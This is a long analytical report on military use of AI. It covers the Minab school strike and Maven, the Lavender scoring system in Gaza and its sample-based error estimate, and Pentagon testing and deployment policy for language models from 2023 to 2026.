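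Identifying the object is also only part of the decision to strike, because correctly labelling a building does not help establish who is inside. Kane and Chaudhry point out that American targeting doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

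On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Munitions experts identified the remains of American Tomahawk missiles. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. The school had a website, and satellite images showed playground markings.

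Within two weeks, American officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer, reported that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose "target coding" marked the school as a military target. The Pentagon has been much more guarded in public. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but would not accept responsibility while a fuller investigation was under way.

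A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces carried out the attack, and concluded that it was a war crime. The mission found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes. It said the Americans had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, as Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports. It also said they had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That intelligence was presumably recent, so an outdated database may not fully explain the strike. The error could have been in the database, in the intelligence about the commander, or in both.

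Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's own findings until after the November midterm elections. There is no sign that they have released them since.

#### Whether AI played a part

Accounts of Maven's role differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* based that conclusion on unnamed sources. In August, Kane and Chaudhry also thought the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

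EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

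These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people created the false record and failed to correct it, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation more than the record justified. This would have happened even with flawless image-recognition models, so a test of how well Maven recognises trucks would not have revealed the weakness.

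Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Semafor reports that human reviewers would have gone over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before it. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer vision check that compares old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they asked for one.

An analyst had questioned the target's military label as early as 2019, but the site kept passing revalidation, according to a letter to the defence secretary published by Senator Kaine's office. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school because of technical failures in its databases. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had displayed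 warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

All of this comes from anonymous sources or second-hand summaries, and the Pentagon's report may contradict some of it, but it suggests that haste did more damage than faulty recognition. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. An officer with a long list and a few minutes has a strong incentive to dismiss a warning that the intelligence is old, especially if most such warnings turn out not to matter.

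A later experiment shows that a newer language model might not have caught the mistake. In simulated trials published in November by the testing company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly classed a primary school in Iran as a target 69 to 72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The trials took place outside the Pentagon's systems, so the percentages don't measure Maven's accuracy in the war.

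#### The records that would settle it

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. A yes or no answer would leave most of the matter unresolved. Investigators would also need the site's full target file, including every revalidation since the wall was built, the images analysts consulted and the doubts they recorded. Maven's logs from before the strike would be needed too, to show which record produced the recommendation, how the system ranked the site, and whether a computer vision or language model had processed the entry.

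Maven's role in the strike depends on the order of events. If planners had put the site on the strike list before Maven recommended it, the software repeated a mistake that people had already made. If Maven picked the site out of thousands of dormant records, its ranking helped cause the strike. Logs of what the reviewers opened, how long they spent and which warnings they dismissed would show whether they had really checked the target.

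The military also has a standard procedure that could provide some of the answers. In the last of three reviews after a strike, analysts examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that analysts would almost always do this immediately after such a notable strike. Nobody had ordered that review for the school in Minab, and it had not begun by early July.

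## Israel's Lavender system and its sample check

Israeli intelligence officers say that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that Lavender is only a database and that human analysts identify every target. According to the officers, the army measured Lavender's error rate and changed its policy because of the result. The published passages of Feinberg's memo on Maven, by contrast, cite no error rate.

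The officers' account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war that began on 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, points out that interviews like these are the main source of public information about Lavender.

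### How Lavender reportedly worked

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An analyst first had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas, then find out his address, his phone number and when he was at home. After Hamas's attack of 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of the group's military wing as a target it could bomb at home. The old procedure worked for a few dozen names but not for tens of thousands. Israel had also not routinely tracked junior members, so it didn't know who they were.

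According to the officers, developers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

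A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, explains how to build a machine like Lavender but doesn't mention Lavender by name. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians do these things, especially in wartime, so the army had good reason to check Lavender's results before relying on them.

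### The sample of several hundred

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and concluded that it was right in 90% of cases. The army had been using Lavender as an auxiliary tool, but then authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. The officers said they had to treat a mark from Lavender much like an order, and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

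Parts of this procedure were sound. Random sampling prevented anyone from choosing the easy cases, and the checkers gave their superiors a number they could act on. The sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked, so the number measures how often its marks were correct (precision), not what share of the people it was meant to find it actually marked (detection rate).

The exact sample size is not public. If it was 300, the checkers judged that Lavender had marked 270 people correctly. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance between samples, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 90%, from about 87% to 93%. If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The error rates at the ends of the interval would give about 2,400 and 5,000 people.

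These figures count the people Lavender marked. They don't measure deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and often killed others when it bombed a home. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the IDF denies. Under such a policy, thousands of civilians could have died even if the system had never marked the wrong person.

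A sample could not settle whether 90% accuracy was good enough, because that was a moral and legal judgement. One officer defended accepting that figure by saying that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior suspect. Another, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but Abraham reports no accuracy figure for human judgement to compare with Lavender's.

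### What the interval leaves out

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Checking 3,000 people would have narrowed it to between 89% and 91%, but would not have reduced several larger uncertainties.

The 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as a militant. Abraham describes it in one place as the share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas, and in another he treats the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. Those are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers did the same, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If 30 of the 270 people judged to be correctly marked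 were not fighters, the precision for actual fighters would be 240 out of 300, or 80%, and the number of people wrongly marked would rise to 7,400.

The check's reliability also depends on what evidence the checkers used. Lavender sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A checker looking at the same phone records could easily make the same mistake and confirm the mark. Independent evidence, such as a captured membership list, would have made the check much stronger. Abraham's sources don't say whether the checkers had any, or whether they knew each person's score before judging the case.

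The army then reportedly lowered the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to produce more. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them are likely to be marked wrongly. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 90% of them were marked correctly. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people and only 70% of those were marked correctly, the list would include 2,000 wrongly marked people from the first group and 5,100 from the second. That is 7,100 people, or 19% of the list, even though the original check measured the first group accurately.

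The error rate of a system like this changes with the threshold. Tara John of CNN reported that Lavender "was known to have a 10% error rate", as though the rate were fixed. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. The estimate of 3,700 may therefore combine an error rate from one threshold with a list from another. The army would have needed a new sample after each change to know the error rate, and none of the officers mentions one.

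Conditions in Gaza also changed as people fled their homes, lost their phones or gave them to relatives. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had passed his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". These errors probably became more common as the war went on. The sample check tested only whether Lavender had marked the right people, not whether the army could then find them. Separate software tracked the marked people and alerted officers when a target came home, but the officers said the target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb hit.

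### The 20-second review

A person still had to approve each target, and these reviews could have given the army a second source of evidence about Lavender's accuracy. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At an error rate of 10%, someone reviewing 50 people a day would see about five who had been wrongly marked. If reviewers had checked the underlying intelligence and recorded every rejection, the army could have seen the error rate rise when the threshold fell.

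But the reviewers weren't looking for most of these errors. The officers said they only had to check that a junior suspect was male, which they could often tell from a voice recording. The army assumed that Hamas's military wing contained no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would catch a phone a militant gave to his wife, but not one he gave to his son.

The reviews were more thorough at first, but B. said that his team cut them back after finding that Lavender was right most of the time. That decision removed checks that could have revealed a later decline in accuracy.

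Commanders also wanted speed. In an opinion essay for +972, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, a total that includes targets other than people marked by Lavender. A reviewer who stopped to investigate a doubtful case would have been working against this pressure for speed.

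Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Reviewing them for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or more than 18 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. The army may have considered that too slow, but it could have spent half an hour on each person in a fresh random sample of 740, or one in 50, which would have taken only 370 hours.

Automation bias may have contributed, but it can't be the main explanation if the officers are right that the procedure was to look no further. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which US Army cadets at West Point dropped their own identification to follow incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the general public. This suggests that soldiers can resist bad advice fairly well. But the participants made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender's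 reviewers saw the machine's answer first and had 20 seconds to check it.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF reject most of this. They told the Guardian, which had seen the officers' accounts, that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. In a longer explanation, first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) add that an entry in Lavender can never be the sole basis for a target. They say an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. They also say these tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to information.

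The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Shor. According to *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese magazine article about the directors, the film features 24 anonymous interviewees from the army and the intelligence services. The interviewees describe software that learns the calling patterns of known Hamas members and looks for similar patterns among tens of thousands of monitored phones. This fits the 2024 account but does not independently confirm it, because Abraham worked on both.

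In response, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served in the army. A military official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first (*IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, 2026). The military also denied that its binding directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

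The objection about the seven stages has some force, because later stages may have stopped strikes that the interviewees assumed had gone ahead. But by the IDF's own description, intelligence analysts identify the targets, so officers in the later stages could estimate civilian harm carefully and still not notice that a target was not a militant.

Many of the denials also concern what the directives require, whereas the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts were supposed to examine each case independently but spent 20 seconds on it. The IDF neither confirmed nor denied that anyone checked a sample, either in its reply to the Guardian or in its longer explanation.

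Some evidence for a scoring system is independent of the anonymous officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham obtained footage in which the speaker says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IDF does not try to predict who is a terrorist, although the speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. The sample check, the 90% figure, the lower threshold and the 20-second review come only from anonymous officers' accounts, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone.

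The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said it was only some weeks later that the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the sample check may have influenced far fewer strikes than the size of the list suggests.

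### Evidence since 2024

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. This is a scholarly opinion, and no court appears to have ruled on the system. RUSI, a British think tank, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

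The army may now be able to test Lavender properly. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a military intelligence database that in May 2025 listed 47,653 people considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the army had compiled it from the groups' internal documents, which the reporters could not verify.

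There is no public comparison of this database with the people Lavender marked in October 2023. Such a comparison would give a new estimate of Lavender's precision and a first estimate of how many militants it missed. It would have to allow for people who joined after 2023 and for gaps in the documents, and it would be worthless if Lavender's marks had helped decide who went into the database.

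## Pentagon guidance on language models, 2023 to 2026

Israeli officers could reportedly give Lavender a single error rate because it performed only one task. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text, can write a reply to almost any request, so no single number could describe its performance. It can also hallucinate, meaning it produces false statements as fluently as true ones. Pentagon officials knew about this and other faults by 2023, and described them to staff in a series of memos and guides while giving more and more people access to the models.

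### The first warnings

On 10 August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence set up Task Force Lima within the CDAO to lead the department's work on generative AI. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions "significant new risks" but doesn't list them or specify any tests. The deputy secretary wanted the task force to both evaluate and speed up promising projects. People who run trials are well placed to find faults but may be reluctant to recommend stopping.

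The Navy issued its own warning within a month. Federal News Network reported that the Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, told staff that language models save every prompt and that people had to verify what the models wrote.

Later in 2023 the CDAO issued interim guidance for the whole department. The CDAO kept the text internal, but a spokesperson described the main points in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The risks named in the guidance were inaccuracy and bias inherited from training data, copyright violations, leaks of government information and weaker cybersecurity. The CDAO urged units to document the risks of each use, justify the ones they accepted and plan how to reduce the rest, rather than ban the tools outright. It advised users to cross-check every output. The spokesperson's summary mentions no test that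 a model had to pass.

The only firm prohibition among these points was that staff could not enter classified or sensitive unclassified information into public chatbots. Captain Xavier Lugo, the task force's commander, acknowledged that existing law and policy already forbade this. The other points were mostly advice, although the armed services could add stricter rules.

The advice to check everything made individual users responsible for accuracy. An officer can fully check a model's summary of an 80-page contract only by reading the contract, which cancels most of the time saved. Many users will check only the parts that look odd, even though hallucinations usually look plausible.

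### The 2024 guardrails

On 12 July 2024 the CDAO followed the interim guidance with a memo called "Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence". Its title suggests it was meant to help units write their own rules. It gained force where other documents referred to it. For example, *DoDI 5400.19*, a Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, requires staff to verify that information is suitable for release in accordance with a CDAO memo dated 12 July 2024, which is almost certainly this one.

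The Marine Corps (2024) went further in its guidance of 4 December. It warned that generative AI can produce "inaccurate, misleading, false, and biased results", and that the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. It therefore told developers to test their systems in a controlled environment and to repeat the tests regularly. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, a tester who asks it once will probably see no error, but one who asks it 20 times should see about two.

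Much of the Marine Corps document is written as an order. Units had to register their pilot projects, and systems on the department's networks needed an official's approval. Users were responsible for any output they accepted and were told to "distrust and verify" all of it. But the Corps set no pass mark and didn't specify how many prompts a test should include or how often to repeat it, so two commands could both comply while gathering very different amounts of evidence.

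A week later the CDAO published a toolkit to help project leaders apply the July memo. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit contains questions for each stage of a project and 33 tools that an earlier toolkit for AI in general did not have. One is a screening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for their problem. That question is valuable because users can ask it before anyone has spent money on generative AI for the project.

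The CDAO called the toolkit a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which each part of the department does its own checking. Its publication imposed no duties on anyone. However, the Marine Corps had already made commands responsible for using suitable risk frameworks, and it listed the earlier toolkit among them. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said that leaders and troops had to trust AI tools before the department could adopt them faster. A completed questionnaire can create that trust even if nobody has counted the model's errors.

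### Task Force Lima's findings

The CDAO closed Task Force Lima on the day it released the toolkit, 11 December 2024, a few months ahead of schedule. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists as weaknesses hallucinations, security vulnerabilities, a lack of explainability (users can't tell why a model gave a particular answer) and "limited test and evaluation techniques". The last of these made the others harder to manage, because the department had no established way to measure how bad they were.

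The task force concluded that leaders must use generative AI only where it is well suited, and that users must understand a model's limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security. It wanted test teams embedded in pilot projects, guidance in plain language, and experiments to improve understanding before the department deployed models everywhere. It made the CDAO responsible for following new test methods, with DOT&E's help. These recommendations had no deadlines, and the executive summary contains no error rates from the pilots.

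It also found that slow network security approvals and purchasing rules written for hardware were holding the technology back. Officials could accurately quote it in support of either more testing or fewer barriers.

The press drew a more confident conclusion. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) reported that the CDAO had "effectively declared" the technology understood and safeguarded well enough to deploy. This was a fair reading of the CDAO's actions, since it created a permanent cell with $100 million to speed up adoption, but it did not reflect every caveat in the CDAO's findings.

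The article describes three safeguards that officials relied on. One was to run military chatbots on closed networks, which protects secrets but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Another was to put the same question to several models and compare their answers. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may get the same questions wrong. If half of each model's errors are on the same questions, both will be wrong on 5%.

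Officials also favoured retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the model answers from them. This is probably the most useful of the three safeguards for accuracy, because the answer can cite a page for the user to look up. The software can still retrieve the wrong passage, or the model can misread it. Breaking Defense cautioned that none of the safeguards was certain to work.

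### What the 2025 guidebook asks testers to measure

The developmental-test guidebook of February 2025 gives much more specific advice than the memos. In it, the Department of Defense asks government test teams to evaluate the datasets, the models trained on them and the complete systems that contain the models. A fault can enter at any of these levels. For instance, a good model can fail if the system's sensors feed it blurred images.

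The guidebook presents the confusion matrix for models that sort things into categories. This table counts each kind of right and wrong answer. For a model that finds trucks, it has four cells: trucks found, trucks missed, other objects wrongly marked as trucks, and other objects correctly ignored. Testers can calculate the detection rate and precision from these counts.

Testing the complete system includes the people who use it. The guidebook lists human-machine teaming, unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts work together, and calibrated trust, meaning that users' confidence matches the system's reliability. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its users accept 95% of its answers. At least 15% of all answers are then both wrong and accepted, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

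The guidebook also says that testers should report to decision makers on performance and risk from the earliest design stages, instead of delivering one report at the end, ideally through dashboards that are kept nearly up to date. Testers should also help write requirements, so that the finished product can be tested against them. The guidebook warns that both executives and testers will struggle to generalise from particular tests, partly because developers keep altering the models. A useful dashboard would therefore have to show the model version and test conditions alongside any score.

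This advice was less helpful for chatbots. The guidebook left a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions, and a confusion matrix works only when each answer is clearly right or wrong. A contract summary, for example, can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important clause. The guidebook was also optional. Ten months after its publication, the Pentagon began giving its whole workforce a general-purpose chatbot.

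### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The Air Force had already given its staff a chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024 on NIPRNet, the department's network for unclassified work. Task Force Lima treated it as an experimental platform and wanted to expand it and a similar one called CamoGPT, partly because staff without an approved chatbot might paste sensitive material into a commercial one. That was a good reason to provide a chatbot quickly, but it didn't depend on how good the chatbot was.

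In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The new models had cleared Impact Level 5, which allows a system to store and process sensitive unclassified data. Like an authority to operate, this approval concerns only security.

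Officials said ChatGPT would support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Mistakes in this work are usually less dangerous than mistakes in choosing targets, but they can still matter. In June, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described officials using the platform to write reports for Congress, which relies on them to oversee the department.

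#### What the user numbers measure

The platform grew quickly. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) covers the first six months. The total reached almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, the department counted more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

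Not all of these figures measure the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, whereas Hale writes only that 1.5 million workers now use the platform. The June figure is more likely the total number of people who had used the platform, because that total was still only about 1.7 million in early July. If 1.5 million people had used it every day in June, almost nine users in ten would have been on it daily, weekends included. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) called it a platform "used by 3 million", but that is roughly the number of people with access. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) correctly describes the 3 million as people being given access.

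The September number is the most informative because it covers a single week. About two thirds of those eligible, two million people, used the site that week, which shows that it works at scale and that staff want or need a chatbot. If many of them come back every week, they probably find it worth their time.

Staff also have other reasons to use GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has encouraged them to, and the rules on sensitive information exclude most public alternatives. A clerk may therefore use GenAI.mil because it is the only chatbot allowed for the task.

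User numbers are very weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose two million people each get five answers a week. If 1% of the answers contain a serious mistake, that makes 100,000 mistakes a week, and if 10% do, it makes a million. The number of users could be the same in both cases, at least until people noticed. Specialists could distinguish the two cases by checking a random sample of 1,000 answers, where they would expect about ten mistakes in the first case and about 100 in the second. No error rate of this kind appears to be public, even though the January strategy makes usage one of the two main measures for deciding which AI tools get money.

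### The January 2026 strategy

In Hegseth's strategy of 9 January, the Department of War directs the CDAO to agree delivery schedules with vendors so that it can deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. The department makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases, which gives an advantage to companies that can deliver quickly. The strategy is often described as a rule that every new model must reach troops within 30 days, but its wording is slightly narrower. It doesn't explicitly order each unit to switch to each new model, though a unit that kept an old one would be going against its clear intent.

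The department's stated reasons are that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that it can't work with ones that are months or years old. The strategy does not mention hallucinations, which Task Force Lima had listed first among technical problems 13 months earlier. It calls for the CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as another primary buying criterion. These are meant to exclude models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers. They could catch some false statements, but a politically neutral model can still hallucinate, for example by inventing a regulation.

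The strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which comes under Michael, meets monthly to waive non-statutory requirements. It could easily waive much of the guidance described above, because that guidance rests on departmental memos and manuals, and some of it was never compulsory. The board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law. The strategy also tells contracting officials to require terms that allow "any lawful use" of a model.

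The CDAO must also report on how fast projects deploy and update their systems, and must rank a wider group of AI efforts by "speed and impact". The strategy does not require a monthly error rate. An official running one of these projects would know within weeks if deployment was falling behind, but might not learn for a long time that the system's answers were getting worse.

The department's next chatbot took much longer than the 30-day target. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and in June it expected a debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait to months of security testing. Connecting a new vendor takes longer than updating an existing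 vendor's model, so later versions may well arrive faster. Still, the department was willing to delay a model over security, and there is no public sign that it did the same over accuracy.

#### The July demonstrations

The strategy created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader. They include GenAI.mil, Agent Network (AI agents for managing battles), Ender's Foundry (faster simulation) and Swarm Forge (a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI). Users were supposed to demonstrate a first version of each within six months, by 9 July 2026.

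Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They appear to be the only public source for the claim, but other evidence makes it plausible for at least one project, Swarm Forge. When the CDAO's Andrew Mapes spoke about the state of the projects in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), published in May, the office had only recently invited companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge. GenAI.mil, by contrast, was in use before the strategy existed. Project leaders had to show progress to the deputy secretary every month, so some demonstrations may have taken place in private.

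If the demonstrations were late, outsiders lost an early chance to see whether the new approach produced working systems or only quicker deployments. Even successful demonstrations would have shown only what the systems could do, not how often they failed.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the whole national security establishment. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, which Task Force Lima had cited as a basis for its work. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". This is right about the emphasis, but the new memorandum calls for more testing than the January strategy did.

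The memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also makes assurance one of four policy pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, which the memorandum defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The AI must also be robust, meaning that it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. No current language model meets the first definition if it is read literally, since all of them sometimes fail. Agencies will therefore have to decide how much failure they can accept for each use.

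The requirement for new models within 30 days comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum, although Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for it. They also criticise the memorandum for not naming an office responsible for assurance, and on this they are partly right. The president told the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, but he did not name an office that must run the tests and report the results.

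The timing also favours adoption. The 120-day deadline for the test methods fell on 3 October, the same day that agencies had to finish revising their purchasing processes to bring in new models quickly. A schedule that prioritised testing would have made the methods due first. The White House also wants an AI test range, but made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to fund it.

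Unlike the 2024 toolkit, the memorandum binds the agencies it addresses. It requires a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. This could help the people who have been told since 2023 to verify every output, because they can check more effectively if they know which kinds of answer tend to be wrong.

### The case for speed

While testers evaluate a new model, staff use an older one or do the task by hand, and both produce errors. If staff ask ten million questions a month, and the old model gets 4% wrong and the new one 2%, delaying the new model for three months would cause 600,000 extra wrong answers. The delay is worthwhile only if testing prevents more harm than those errors cause.

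The old procedures could cause far longer delays. Kane and Chaudhry, who oppose the 30-day target, report that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey they cite, none of the department's decision makers reported a time under six months. If vendors released a new model every four months, an 18-month approval would leave users four releases behind when they first got access. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported Michael's complaint that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", and the authorisation figures support it.

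In practice, people discover uses and faults that test planners would not have thought of. Task Force Lima called pilot projects a critical first step for this reason, and the Department of War wants feedback from operators "within days not years". The 18th Airborne Corps learned a great deal this way by using Maven in exercises every 90 days.

But the corps had engineers sitting beside its soldiers and a company that tested the algorithms continuously. A GenAI.mil user may not notice a false date, or may correct it without telling anyone. The institution learns from the experience of its millions of users only if someone collects the errors and passes them to the people choosing the next model.

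### What testers can find in 30 days

Kane and Chaudhry argue that a month is too short because a general-purpose model does many jobs and can fail differently at each. The rarer the failures that matter, the more trials testers need. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of a given type, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the task is, say, extracting part numbers from a form, a computer can grade 3,000 answers overnight. If an expert has to spend ten minutes reading each answer, grading takes 500 hours.

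Testing 50 kinds of task that need an expert would take 25,000 hours, or about 156 people working full time for a month. They would have to repeat the work for the next model. The Pentagon could do this for a handful of its most dangerous uses, but not for everything three million people might ask, particularly after the staff cuts in its testing offices. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that testers already know which 50 tasks to examine.

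Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste could slow adoption. Operators who run into failures that nobody warned them about may stop using the tool, as the first Maven users in Somalia did. GenAI.mil's growth shows no sign of this so far. But people forgive a clumsy draft letter more readily than a wrong grid reference, so that growth may not be a guide to how combat units would react.

Kane and Chaudhry's historical example is the Patriot air defence system. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust them. This is strong evidence that unquestioned trust is dangerous, but weaker evidence against a short test period, because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, the Patriot had been tested for decades. Its operators had no way to question the system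 once its assumptions no longer held, and a longer test of a language model would not give its users one either.

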